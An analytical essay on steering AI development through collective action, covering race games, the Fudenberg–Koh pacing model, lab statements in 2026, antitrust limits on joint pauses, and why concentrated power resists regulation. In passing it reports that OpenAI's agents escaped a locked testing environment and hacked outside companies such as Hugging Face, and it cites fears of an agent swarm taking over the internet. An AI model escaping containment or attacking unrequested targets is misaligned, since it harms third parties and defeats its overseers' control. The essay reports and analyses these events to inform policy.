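# Steering AI: the institutions collective action needs, and resistance from concentrated power

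## What does steering AI mean, and why does it require collective action?

Steering AI means using public decisions or binding agreements to influence the pace or direction of AI development, how AI is used, or who benefits from it. A pause in development affects the pace. A law that requires new models to pass a safety test before release affects the direction, because companies must work on whatever the test measures. A rule that bars employers from dismissing people based solely on software output restricts one use without changing the technology. A tax on AI profits, with the revenue going to households, changes who benefits. A company that tests its models voluntarily is not steering in this sense, because its managers can drop the practice at any time.

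Of these four, the pause is the furthest from ordinary policy, though some of the people building AI now want it available. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate halt (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Pacing means slowing or pausing capability development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that four years ago AI models could hardly produce one sensible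 line of code and now they write most of the code big AI companies use, while political institutions still move at their old speed.

The theory of collective action offers a reason why employees would turn to a government even though their own companies would do the slowing.

### Who has to act together

De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, reviewed the scattered research that applies this theory to AI. They define collective action broadly, as the actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result. In a summary of the review, de Neufville (2021) says collective action is needed to agree on rules and standards, to develop AI that benefits people broadly and not just its developers, and to avoid competition or conflict that makes AI unsafe. Some of this is fairly easy. For example, companies that would all profit from a common technical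 standard mostly need to agree on one. It is harder when an actor can gain by working against the common interest. These cases are collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from acting together but each has reason not to do its part.

Collective action problems arise among frontier developers, among citizens and among states. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of general capability, compete with one another, so one that delays a release for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Citizens of a state may share an interest in a good rule, but each has little to gain from working for it. Most governments are more wary of regulating AI too much than too little, according to an essay in Just Security, because they fear driving innovation to other countries.

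The groups depend on one another. A government can compel the developers on its territory to slow down together, which they may be unable to arrange themselves. But somebody has to get the government to act, and it may still refuse as long as rival states do nothing.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something people can enjoy without paying for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting and clean air are the usual examples. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe is also a public good. If a test in California keeps a dangerous model off the market, people in Lagos are safer too, whether or not they contributed.

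Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to contribute to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains the reasoning. If enough others contribute, I get the benefit anyway; if they don't, my contribution won't produce it. Either way, I do better to keep my money. When everyone reasons like this, no one produces the benefit, so a free rider problem can exist even when no one is visibly free riding.

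A citizen can contribute by donating money to a campaign for safety testing, while a developer or a state can contribute by delaying a powerful system, which means giving up an advantage. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), states benefit when other countries restrict dangerous AI but would rather keep their own lead, and they might sign an agreement while continuing development in secret.

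Safety is an imperfect public good, however. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) points out that some safety measures may also advance capabilities, or require advanced capabilities to carry out. Sharing them freely could then spread the abilities a government wants to contain. Some benefits of steering are also private, such as a household's payment from an AI tax. But the law that creates the payments is a public good for everyone who would receive them, including those who did nothing to get it passed.

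### Two games that look alike

Game theory describes the problem facing developers and states more exactly. In a simple example, two developers, A and B, can each pace or race. The table below lists A's payoff first. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better by one point either way, so A races whatever it expects B to do. The same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had paced.

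If winning a race alone is worth less than a safe outcome for both, perhaps because the winner would hold a system it cannot control, the two best outcomes swap places and the rest of the ranking stays the same.

**Assurance game**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A wants to pace if B paces, and to race if B races. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pacing. Pacing gives A 4*p* on average and racing gives 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should pace whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever the value of *p*.

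Political scientists call the assurance game the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) compared it with the prisoner's dilemma to explain why states that want peace may still arm. No higher authority can enforce a bargain between them, and even a sincere government cannot bind its successors. In the stag hunt, suspicion alone can prevent cooperation, because a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt him.

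The games require different institutions, meaning rules and the means to monitor and enforce them, such as a testing law with inspectors and fines. A pledge to test models is not yet an institution because it lacks those means. In the prisoner's dilemma above, somebody has to change the payoffs. If racing always drew a fine of more than one point, pacing would be the better choice whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine must exceed two points. Inspectors and courts also cost money that a more trusting group could save.

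In the assurance game, no fine is needed if each side can see what the other is doing. An inspection that raised A's confidence that B will pace from 40% to 60% would change A's choice. Raising the payoff for pacing alone also helps. If a government guaranteed contracts that raised that payoff from 0 to 0.5, A would need only a one-in-three chance that B would pace too. Monitoring therefore matters in both games. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) includes the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the things that affect whether states cooperate.

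Writers disagree about whether AI developers and states face a prisoner's dilemma. Axios says labs do, in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to superintelligence do not, because the dangers would lead each to prefer joint restraint even to racing while the other holds back. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development fits the prisoner's dilemma only when certain inequalities between the payoffs hold. That seems right, and the inequality that matters concerns whether an actor would still race if it were sure its rival would hold back.

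Public statements rarely settle this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast in summer 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios. But a developer in either game would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, so the remark fits both tables. Beliefs about the prize matter more. Writers in Lawfare object that AI has no finish line comparable to planting a flag on the Moon. If they are right, winning alone is worth less than politicians suppose, and the situation moves toward the assurance game. If one company or state could instead gain a safe and lasting lead, it moves back. (Formal models of racing developers add further variables, such as the number of firms: in one that UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes, each new entrant makes the race riskier.)

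Planners can also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

### Why five firms can outweigh ten million households

Two players each notice what the other does, but citizens number in the millions. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that this makes it a different kind of problem. He claimed that, contrary to common assumption, rational and self-interested people in a large group will not act on a shared interest unless someone compels them or offers them a separate reward for taking part, even if they agree completely about the goal and how to reach it.

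Suppose a lax rule on AI costs each of 10 million households $20 a year, or $200 million in all, and earns each of five firms $20 million a year, or $100 million in all. The net loss to society is $100 million a year. Suppose also that a $10 million campaign would decide whether the rule stays.

Any one of the firms could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $10 million ahead in the first year. No household could sensibly do that to gain $20. If the households split the bill, each would pay $1 for a return of $20, a better deal than the firms would get by splitting theirs ($2 million each for a return of $20 million). But no household's dollar makes a noticeable difference. If every dollar raised the campaign's chance of success by one ten-millionth, a firm's dollar would earn it $2 on average, and a household's dollar would earn it two ten-thousandths of a cent.

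Olson gave three reasons why large groups struggle to act together, and all three apply here. In a larger group, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, and a small subset is less likely to gain enough to justify paying for everyone. Organizing a large group is also expensive. If it cost $1 to reach each household and collect its dollar, the households' bill would double, whereas five firms can settle the matter in a meeting. Olson called a group like the firms, in which at least one member would gain by paying for everything, "privileged", and a group like the households "latent". A privileged group may still fail to act if each firm waits for another to pay, though Olson doubted that all of them would keep making that mistake.

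A fair amount of evidence supports the theory. In his encyclopedia entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) observed that no major country has a majority of its consumers in an organization that works mainly for consumers, and that the unemployed are not organized anywhere. Large groups that last tend to have what he called selective incentives, which benefit only those who contribute or punish those who do not. Some unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer their members insurance and referrals. These incentives are easier to arrange for people who already have a job or a profession, which tilts organized politics further toward people who are already established.

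Olson's argument is best taken as describing a disadvantage that a diffuse public sometimes overcomes, rather than a universal law. People also act from a sense of fairness or a wish to be well thought of, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that manage shared resources without compulsion from a state. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in experiments these motives weaken as groups grow, and the public affected by AI is about as large as a group can be.

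Concentrated power is control by a few firms, officials or states over resources or decisions that many others depend on. The five firms may have a further advantage. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on theories of international political economy in which states often have reason to rely on powerful corporations instead of constraining them. According to the essay in Just Security, those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

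Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its actions or influence, shifts regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests. A captured agency may still have staff, rules and inspections, but the rules come to suit the companies. An industry getting the rules it wants does not prove capture, because the industry may sometimes be right.

### When people want different things

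All of this assumes that the members of a group want the same outcome but fail to reach it. The main objection to treating AI as a collective action problem is that people disagree about whether to steer it at all, and where. In the household example, the firms want a different rule than the households do, so they are not free riding on them. The collective action problem is among the households, and solving it would help them oppose the firms but would not end the conflict.

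Willison (2026) recorded two open letters from summer 2026, one defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and the other titled "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic did not sign the letter on open models. In its own statement, Amodei said the company had never advocated banning such models but warned that they could be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks. People who think wide access to AI is the best protection against concentrated power disagree with those who think it arms terrorists about what to aim for, rather than about whether they can trust each other.

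Sometimes two governments both prefer a common rule to none, but each prefers its own version. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Since inspectors cannot help the governments choose, the governments need a way to bargain or vote, and the loser has to accept the result.

People can make the same argument in either kind of dispute. Chatham House notes that opponents of a slowdown often point to competition between the United States and China. A politician who says that China will not stop may mean that America would willingly slow down if China did, in which case verification could change the politician's mind. Or the politician may want America to win whatever China does. An inspection regime would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about the goal.

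## When would rival AI developers slow down together?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of an AI race in which the players have no way to slow down together. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. Adding teams could make disaster more likely. Giving teams better information about one another's capabilities could also do so, which is more surprising.

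Real companies can change how fast they develop AI from month to month and watch what their rivals release. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximizing firms that can do both, to find out when they would slow down without a government forcing them to.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm in the model picks a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the running total of those speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pause doesn't remove the risk at once, because a dangerous AI model that already exists stays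 dangerous until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* = 0.3, α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, and that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Time is measured in years, and the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both keep to speed *g* forever, they run no risk, and their future profits are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 5 times a year's profit at the current rate. If both race, profits grow faster but could end at any time, and they are worth 1/(*r* − α + β + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ) times a year's profit. Pacing is therefore worth more than racing when λ exceeds 0.1, which is about a 9.5% chance of disaster per year.

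That compares two joint outcomes, but each firm controls only its own speed. If λ = 0.12 and each firm had to choose one speed and keep it forever, the payoffs, with A's listed first, would form a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 5.0, 5.0 | 2.7, 5.9 |
| **A races** | 5.9, 2.7 | 4.5, 4.5 |

In either column, A does better by racing. Pacing can still last in the model because B can respond. If A speeds up, B sees it and speeds up too, so A ends up with about 4.5 instead of 5.9. A is therefore better off keeping to the safe pace as long as it believes B will too.

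Whether this works depends on the risk. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, and found cutoffs at (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which are 0.10 and 0.15 in the example. They state the result for an "effective hazard", which equals λ when the risk is constant.

| Hazard λ | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which is an equilibrium? |
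|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 5 | Only pacing |

The cutoffs are the profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that slows from racing to the safe pace loses 0.15 a year in profit growth from its own progress. If its rival slows too, the firm gets 0.05 back, because the rival's progress would have cut into its profits, so the net loss is 0.10. For a firm that values safety at between 0.10 and 0.15 a year, slowing down is worthwhile if its rival does the same but not if it slows alone, which makes this an assurance game.

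When λ is below 0.10, the firms are not trapped in a race, because both prefer racing. They would still prefer it at λ = 0.08, when the chance of disaster is nearly 8% every year. In the model, the only loss from a disaster is the firms' own future profits, and everyone else would presumably judge the risk differently. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of the wider losses into account.

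Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. Two evenly matched firms that are already far above the threshold will keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. With λ at 0.12, they would pause only if the wait were shorter than about five and a half months. At 0.20, they would wait up to about 19 months. Firms may therefore reject a slowdown that both would have accepted earlier. Faster safety research helps because firms give up less by keeping to the safe pace. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.04 and 0.06.

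### What rivals cannot see

AI companies use their models internally before releasing them. In an extension of the model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag. A firm can then race in secret throughout the lag, and by the time its rival notices, the lead is permanent.

In the example, when λ is 0.12, pacing holds only if the lag is shorter than about 2.4 years. When λ is 0.105, the limit is six months. With longer lags, the firms face the prisoner's dilemma again. When λ is 0.15 or higher, pacing can hold at any lag, although joint racing remains an equilibrium.

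Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting in an independent evaluator of AI systems such as METR. So information about rivals helps when teams can respond to what they learn, although it adds to the danger when they choose only once.

Recent events cast doubt on the extension's assumption that systems a company has not deployed pose no risk. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and, as Axios reported, hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If undeployed models are dangerous too, secrecy hides part of the danger as well as the cheating.

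### Does AI development fit a single game?

In the two-firm model, a leader that slows down also slows the frontier until its rival catches up. The industry has more than two firms, and with a third close behind, the leader may achieve very little by slowing down. OpenAI expects the capabilities of its newest models to spread beyond a few laboratories, including through open models. Dasdan, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, describes a related problem in which each actor bears a smaller share of the harm it causes as the number of actors grows, while the temptation to defect stays the same.

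The firms in the model also know the risk exactly. In the example, a yearly hazard of 0.09 leads to racing and one of 0.11 can sustain pacing, but nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that finely. If one firm believes the yearly hazard is 0.05 and the other believes it is 0.20, the more worried firm may want an agreement that its rival would consider a pure loss.

The assumption I find least convincing is not about numbers.

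In the model, the danger depends only on how capable the leading system is, not on who built it. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Such a lab would see racing as a safety measure, and a higher risk would strengthen its case for staying ahead.

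Dasdan offers a checklist for deciding whether a situation is a true "structural tragedy". It has five conditions:

- There are several independent actors.
- Each faces a two-way choice that can harm the others.
- Defecting pays more whatever the others do.
- Everyone would be better off if all held back.
- Enforcement is difficult.

The third and fourth conditions together guarantee a single bad equilibrium when the game is played once. In the worked example, both hold at λ = 0.12 if the firms must choose once and for all, but they no longer both hold once each firm can see the other and respond. At λ = 0.05, holding back would leave both firms worse off, and at 0.20, a firm no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. The same companies could therefore move from one game to another as the risk grows or as evaluators arrive. Dasdan also ranks AI governance above climate change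 and nuclear weapons on a "Tragedy Index", but calls it heuristic, and a single score cannot capture these shifts.

### What the companies have said and done

For several years, AI developers seemed to be in a prisoner's dilemma. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but Felstead recounts that no lab paused.

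In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In a June essay that Felstead quotes, the company's institute argued that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. It also argued that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The company added that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This offer is consistent with either game, because in a prisoner's dilemma its condition may never be met.

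The employees' statement of July 2026, Pacing the Frontier (2026), starts from the same problem. Its signers wrote that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down on its own, so they appealed to the US government. The statement had 1,134 signatures at its launch on July 28, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). By September 13 it had 1,386 signatures, the figure that Fudenberg and Koh cite.

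John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge is useful in an assurance game. But The Decoder observed that the signatories disagree with one another, and a signature doesn't show how much risk a person would accept before slowing down.

Company leaders went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that both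 men supported his call. In the model's terms, the leaders had raised their estimates of λ, which made pacing more attractive to all of them at about the same time.

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. This makes the company easier to watch without obliging it to slow down, and it fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding about secrecy. But its value for coordination is limited until rivals let evaluators in too, because Anthropic cannot respond to actions by rivals that it cannot see.

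OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that a September pause in training and evaluating its top models came "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This is some evidence that a company will stop even if its rivals don't. However, a company whose own agents have just escaped has reasons to stop that have nothing to do with its rivals, and pausing to fix a problem is a much smaller sacrifice than lasting restraint.

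### A limit needs a yardstick

By October the companies were discussing specific arrangements. Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had considered, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, which stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based on a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), commenting on the proposal, read it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That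 seems too harsh, because capability never stops rising under Fudenberg and Koh's safe pace either, and the limits would still matter if a missing safeguard actually held a company back.

The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model after its first stage of training predicts the next fragment of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

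Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with his company's own figures and two objections. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scales are not comparable. A cap on loss would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards high-scoring outputs, and Kaplan warned that this might be more dangerous. As an example, he compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

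These objections challenge the basis of any pacing arrangement. In the model, a firm paces because its rival would notice if it sped up, but the rival would notice nothing if the firm could make its AI models much more capable without changing their official score. Kaplan's post also raised the idea of evaluators inside the labs, whereas Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier. An evaluator could solve the problem of incompatible scales by running the same test on every company's models, but someone would still have to choose a test that covers the later stages of training.

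### Would an agreement be legal?

Antitrust law might prevent companies from signing an agreement even if they all supported the measure. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, without considering justifications. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

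Felstead shows how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. The risk is low if each company decides for itself, because there is no Section 1 violation without an agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with a common auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses. This would be easier to defend than a pact, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause credible are also good evidence of an agreement.

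Safety may not be an adequate defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and the prospect of years in court may be enough to deter companies from coordinating. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit alleging that the four companies coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers.

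AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators tried to add one to a defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration called the request "moat-digging" because it suspects the companies want protection from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

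An exemption may not be necessary for most safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. This is compatible with Felstead's view, since sharing test methods is very different from agreeing to withhold products. US agencies could also clarify the rules through their inquiry into collaboration between competitors, which they opened on February 23, 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, wrote in its comments to the agencies that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A joint pause does restrict output, so its defenders would have to show that the added safety benefits consumers more than the restriction harms them.

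Fudenberg and Koh's firms need no contract, because each watches the other and chooses its own speed. This is close to the voluntary pausing that Felstead considers legally safe. AI companies could try the same by publishing their capabilities, letting evaluators in and slowing down independently. But without promises from the others, each company would have to trust its own reading of their intentions, and the companies cannot yet agree on how to measure one another's models. A law requiring every developer to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term.

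## Why might firms and governments with power over AI resist steering?

A law that made every developer stop at the same thresholds would solve the companies' antitrust problem. It would also shift decisions from a few executives and officials to a regulator. How hard they fight it depends on what they control and what they expect to lose.

### Who controls what

AI developers depend on a chain of suppliers with the fewest companies at its start. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of the ones that developers use to train AI. Nvidia had more than $200 billion in revenue in the fiscal year ending in January 2026, mostly from data centers. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated that Amazon,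 Microsoft and Google received about 63% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025.

Much of the capital comes from the same few companies. In early 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year, Google's parent company $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. In February, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it partly owns companies that compete with each other and with Amazon, and it supplies them too.

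The US military is a small customer by comparison. Its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. But it decides who may work on classified networks, and it can switch suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration was being fast-tracked. In September, the department's technology chief said about 90% of the classified work had already moved (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

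Control is most contested at the level of models. Chinese companies and others publish open-weight models, and the French company Mistral is building models for defense. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost them overnight, as Constantin recounts. Nobody could have cut them off from an open-weight model they had already downloaded, but they would still have needed chips to run it and far more chips to train its successor.

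### Several reasons to say no

Profit is the most obvious motive. A company that expects to earn billions from a model loses money if a regulator delays its release. Past investment is another reason to resist, because chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. If a company has $10 billion of chips that last five years, six idle months cost it $1 billion in depreciation alone. A pause in training doesn't have to leave the chips idle, though, since the company can use them to serve customers. Compensation could in principle satisfy an executive worried about lost profit or depreciation.

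Compensation would not satisfy a firm or government that fears falling behind, but a rule that reliably bound every competitor might. Others believe that regulation does harm. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". This can be a serious argument. If AI would lead to a treatment that prevents 100,000 deaths a year, a six-month delay would result in 50,000 deaths. But if the same delay lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save about 800,000 lives on average. The disagreement is largely about how likely such a disaster is, which nobody can measure. Some opponents of regulation also object on ideological grounds to the state directing research, regardless of these estimates.

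Finally, people in charge like to keep the freedom to decide each case as it comes. An executive may therefore oppose a law even while accepting every safety measure it would require.

These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because people can sincerely hold beliefs they profit from. How they respond to a proposed rule reveals more than what they say in speeches. For example, an executive who rejects a rule that would bind all rivals equally probably has some motive besides fear of falling behind.

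Governments have most of these motives and some of their own. AI companies pay taxes, and their investment adds to growth before the next election. AI also lets security agencies search more recordings and messages than human staff could review. It promises military advantage too, which officials in Washington usually discuss with China in mind. A government may therefore willingly regulate what companies sell to the public but resist limits on what it buys for itself.

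### Losing income and losing power

Rulers have sometimes blocked technologies that would have made their countries richer. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that the strongest resistance should come from people whose political position is at stake. A ruler who stood to lose only income could allow the technology and tax the gains, but one who might also lose power can't count on being there to collect the tax.

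They developed the idea in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) and called it the political replacement effect. In a simplified version, a change brings a ruler a gain of *G* but lowers the chance of keeping power, which is worth *V*, from *q* to *q′*. The ruler accepts the change only if *G* is greater than (*q* − *q′*)*V*. With invented numbers, let *G* be 10 and *V* be 100.

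| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power without the change | With the change | Expected loss | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 99% | 95% | 4 | Accepts |
| Strong but vulnerable | 90% | 60% | 30 | Blocks |
| Already contested | 50% | 45% | 5 | Accepts |

Rulers resist change most when they face moderate competition for power, because a secure ruler has little to fear and one who already faces strong rivals has little advantage left to protect. Acemoglu and Robinson's examples of rulers blocking change include the monarchs of Russia and Austria-Hungary in the early 19th century, who held back railways and factories partly because they feared the workers and towns that would come with them. Russia changed course after losing the Crimean War, which fits another of their predictions, that a threat from abroad makes blocking more dangerous for the ruler.

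AI reverses part of this story, since today's powerful actors mostly promote the new technology. A new institution, rather than the technology, could threaten their position. The argument implies that a company would fight harder against a permanent authority that could stop its training runs than against an equally costly tax. A foreign threat would also work differently, by giving governments a reason to speed up AI and avoid constraints on it. The theory fits governments better than companies, because a company's managers do not rule anyone and, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can gain from an arrangement that holds all of them back.

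### Why the public cannot simply pay them off

Suppose a safety authority would cost AI companies $10 billion a year and be worth $30 billion a year to the public. If taxpayers gave the companies $20 billion a year to accept it, both sides would be $10 billion a year better off. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome like this one, whoever holds the rights at the start.

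*Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) explains why such bargains fail in politics. Courts can enforce a contract between two companies because they have the state's power behind them, but no one can enforce a contract against the state itself, so whoever holds political power later can break it. The companies in the example would worry that a future legislature would keep the authority and cancel the payments. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot guarantee it will keep its promise.

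The public has the same worry in reverse. Companies that stay unregulated might promise each household $1,000 a year from AI profits for 30 years. The promise would be worth $30,000 if they kept it. But if there were a 20% chance before each payment after the first that they would cancel the scheme for good, households could expect only about $5,000 in total. The risk may also grow over time. Today the public could punish a broken promise with new taxes or strikes, but that might become much harder once the companies no longer need many workers.

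Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050, and the state supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Giving households shares in AI companies now would be more credible than promising them income later, because shareholders already have legal rights. A later government could still tax the shares away, but it would have to do so openly and against millions of owners.

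### Do rulers need the public?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, companies and governments have less reason to treat them well, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Losses in one area also spread to others, because people with less economic power have less political influence to protect what they have left.

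Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil. In their account, companies first stop hiring junior staff and then replace people higher up. As wages shrink, the government relies more on taxing AI companies than on taxing workers, and it gains less from schools and hospitals that keep workers productive. Strikes also become less effective. Police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse to act against their neighbors, but automated surveillance and weapons could remove this last check.

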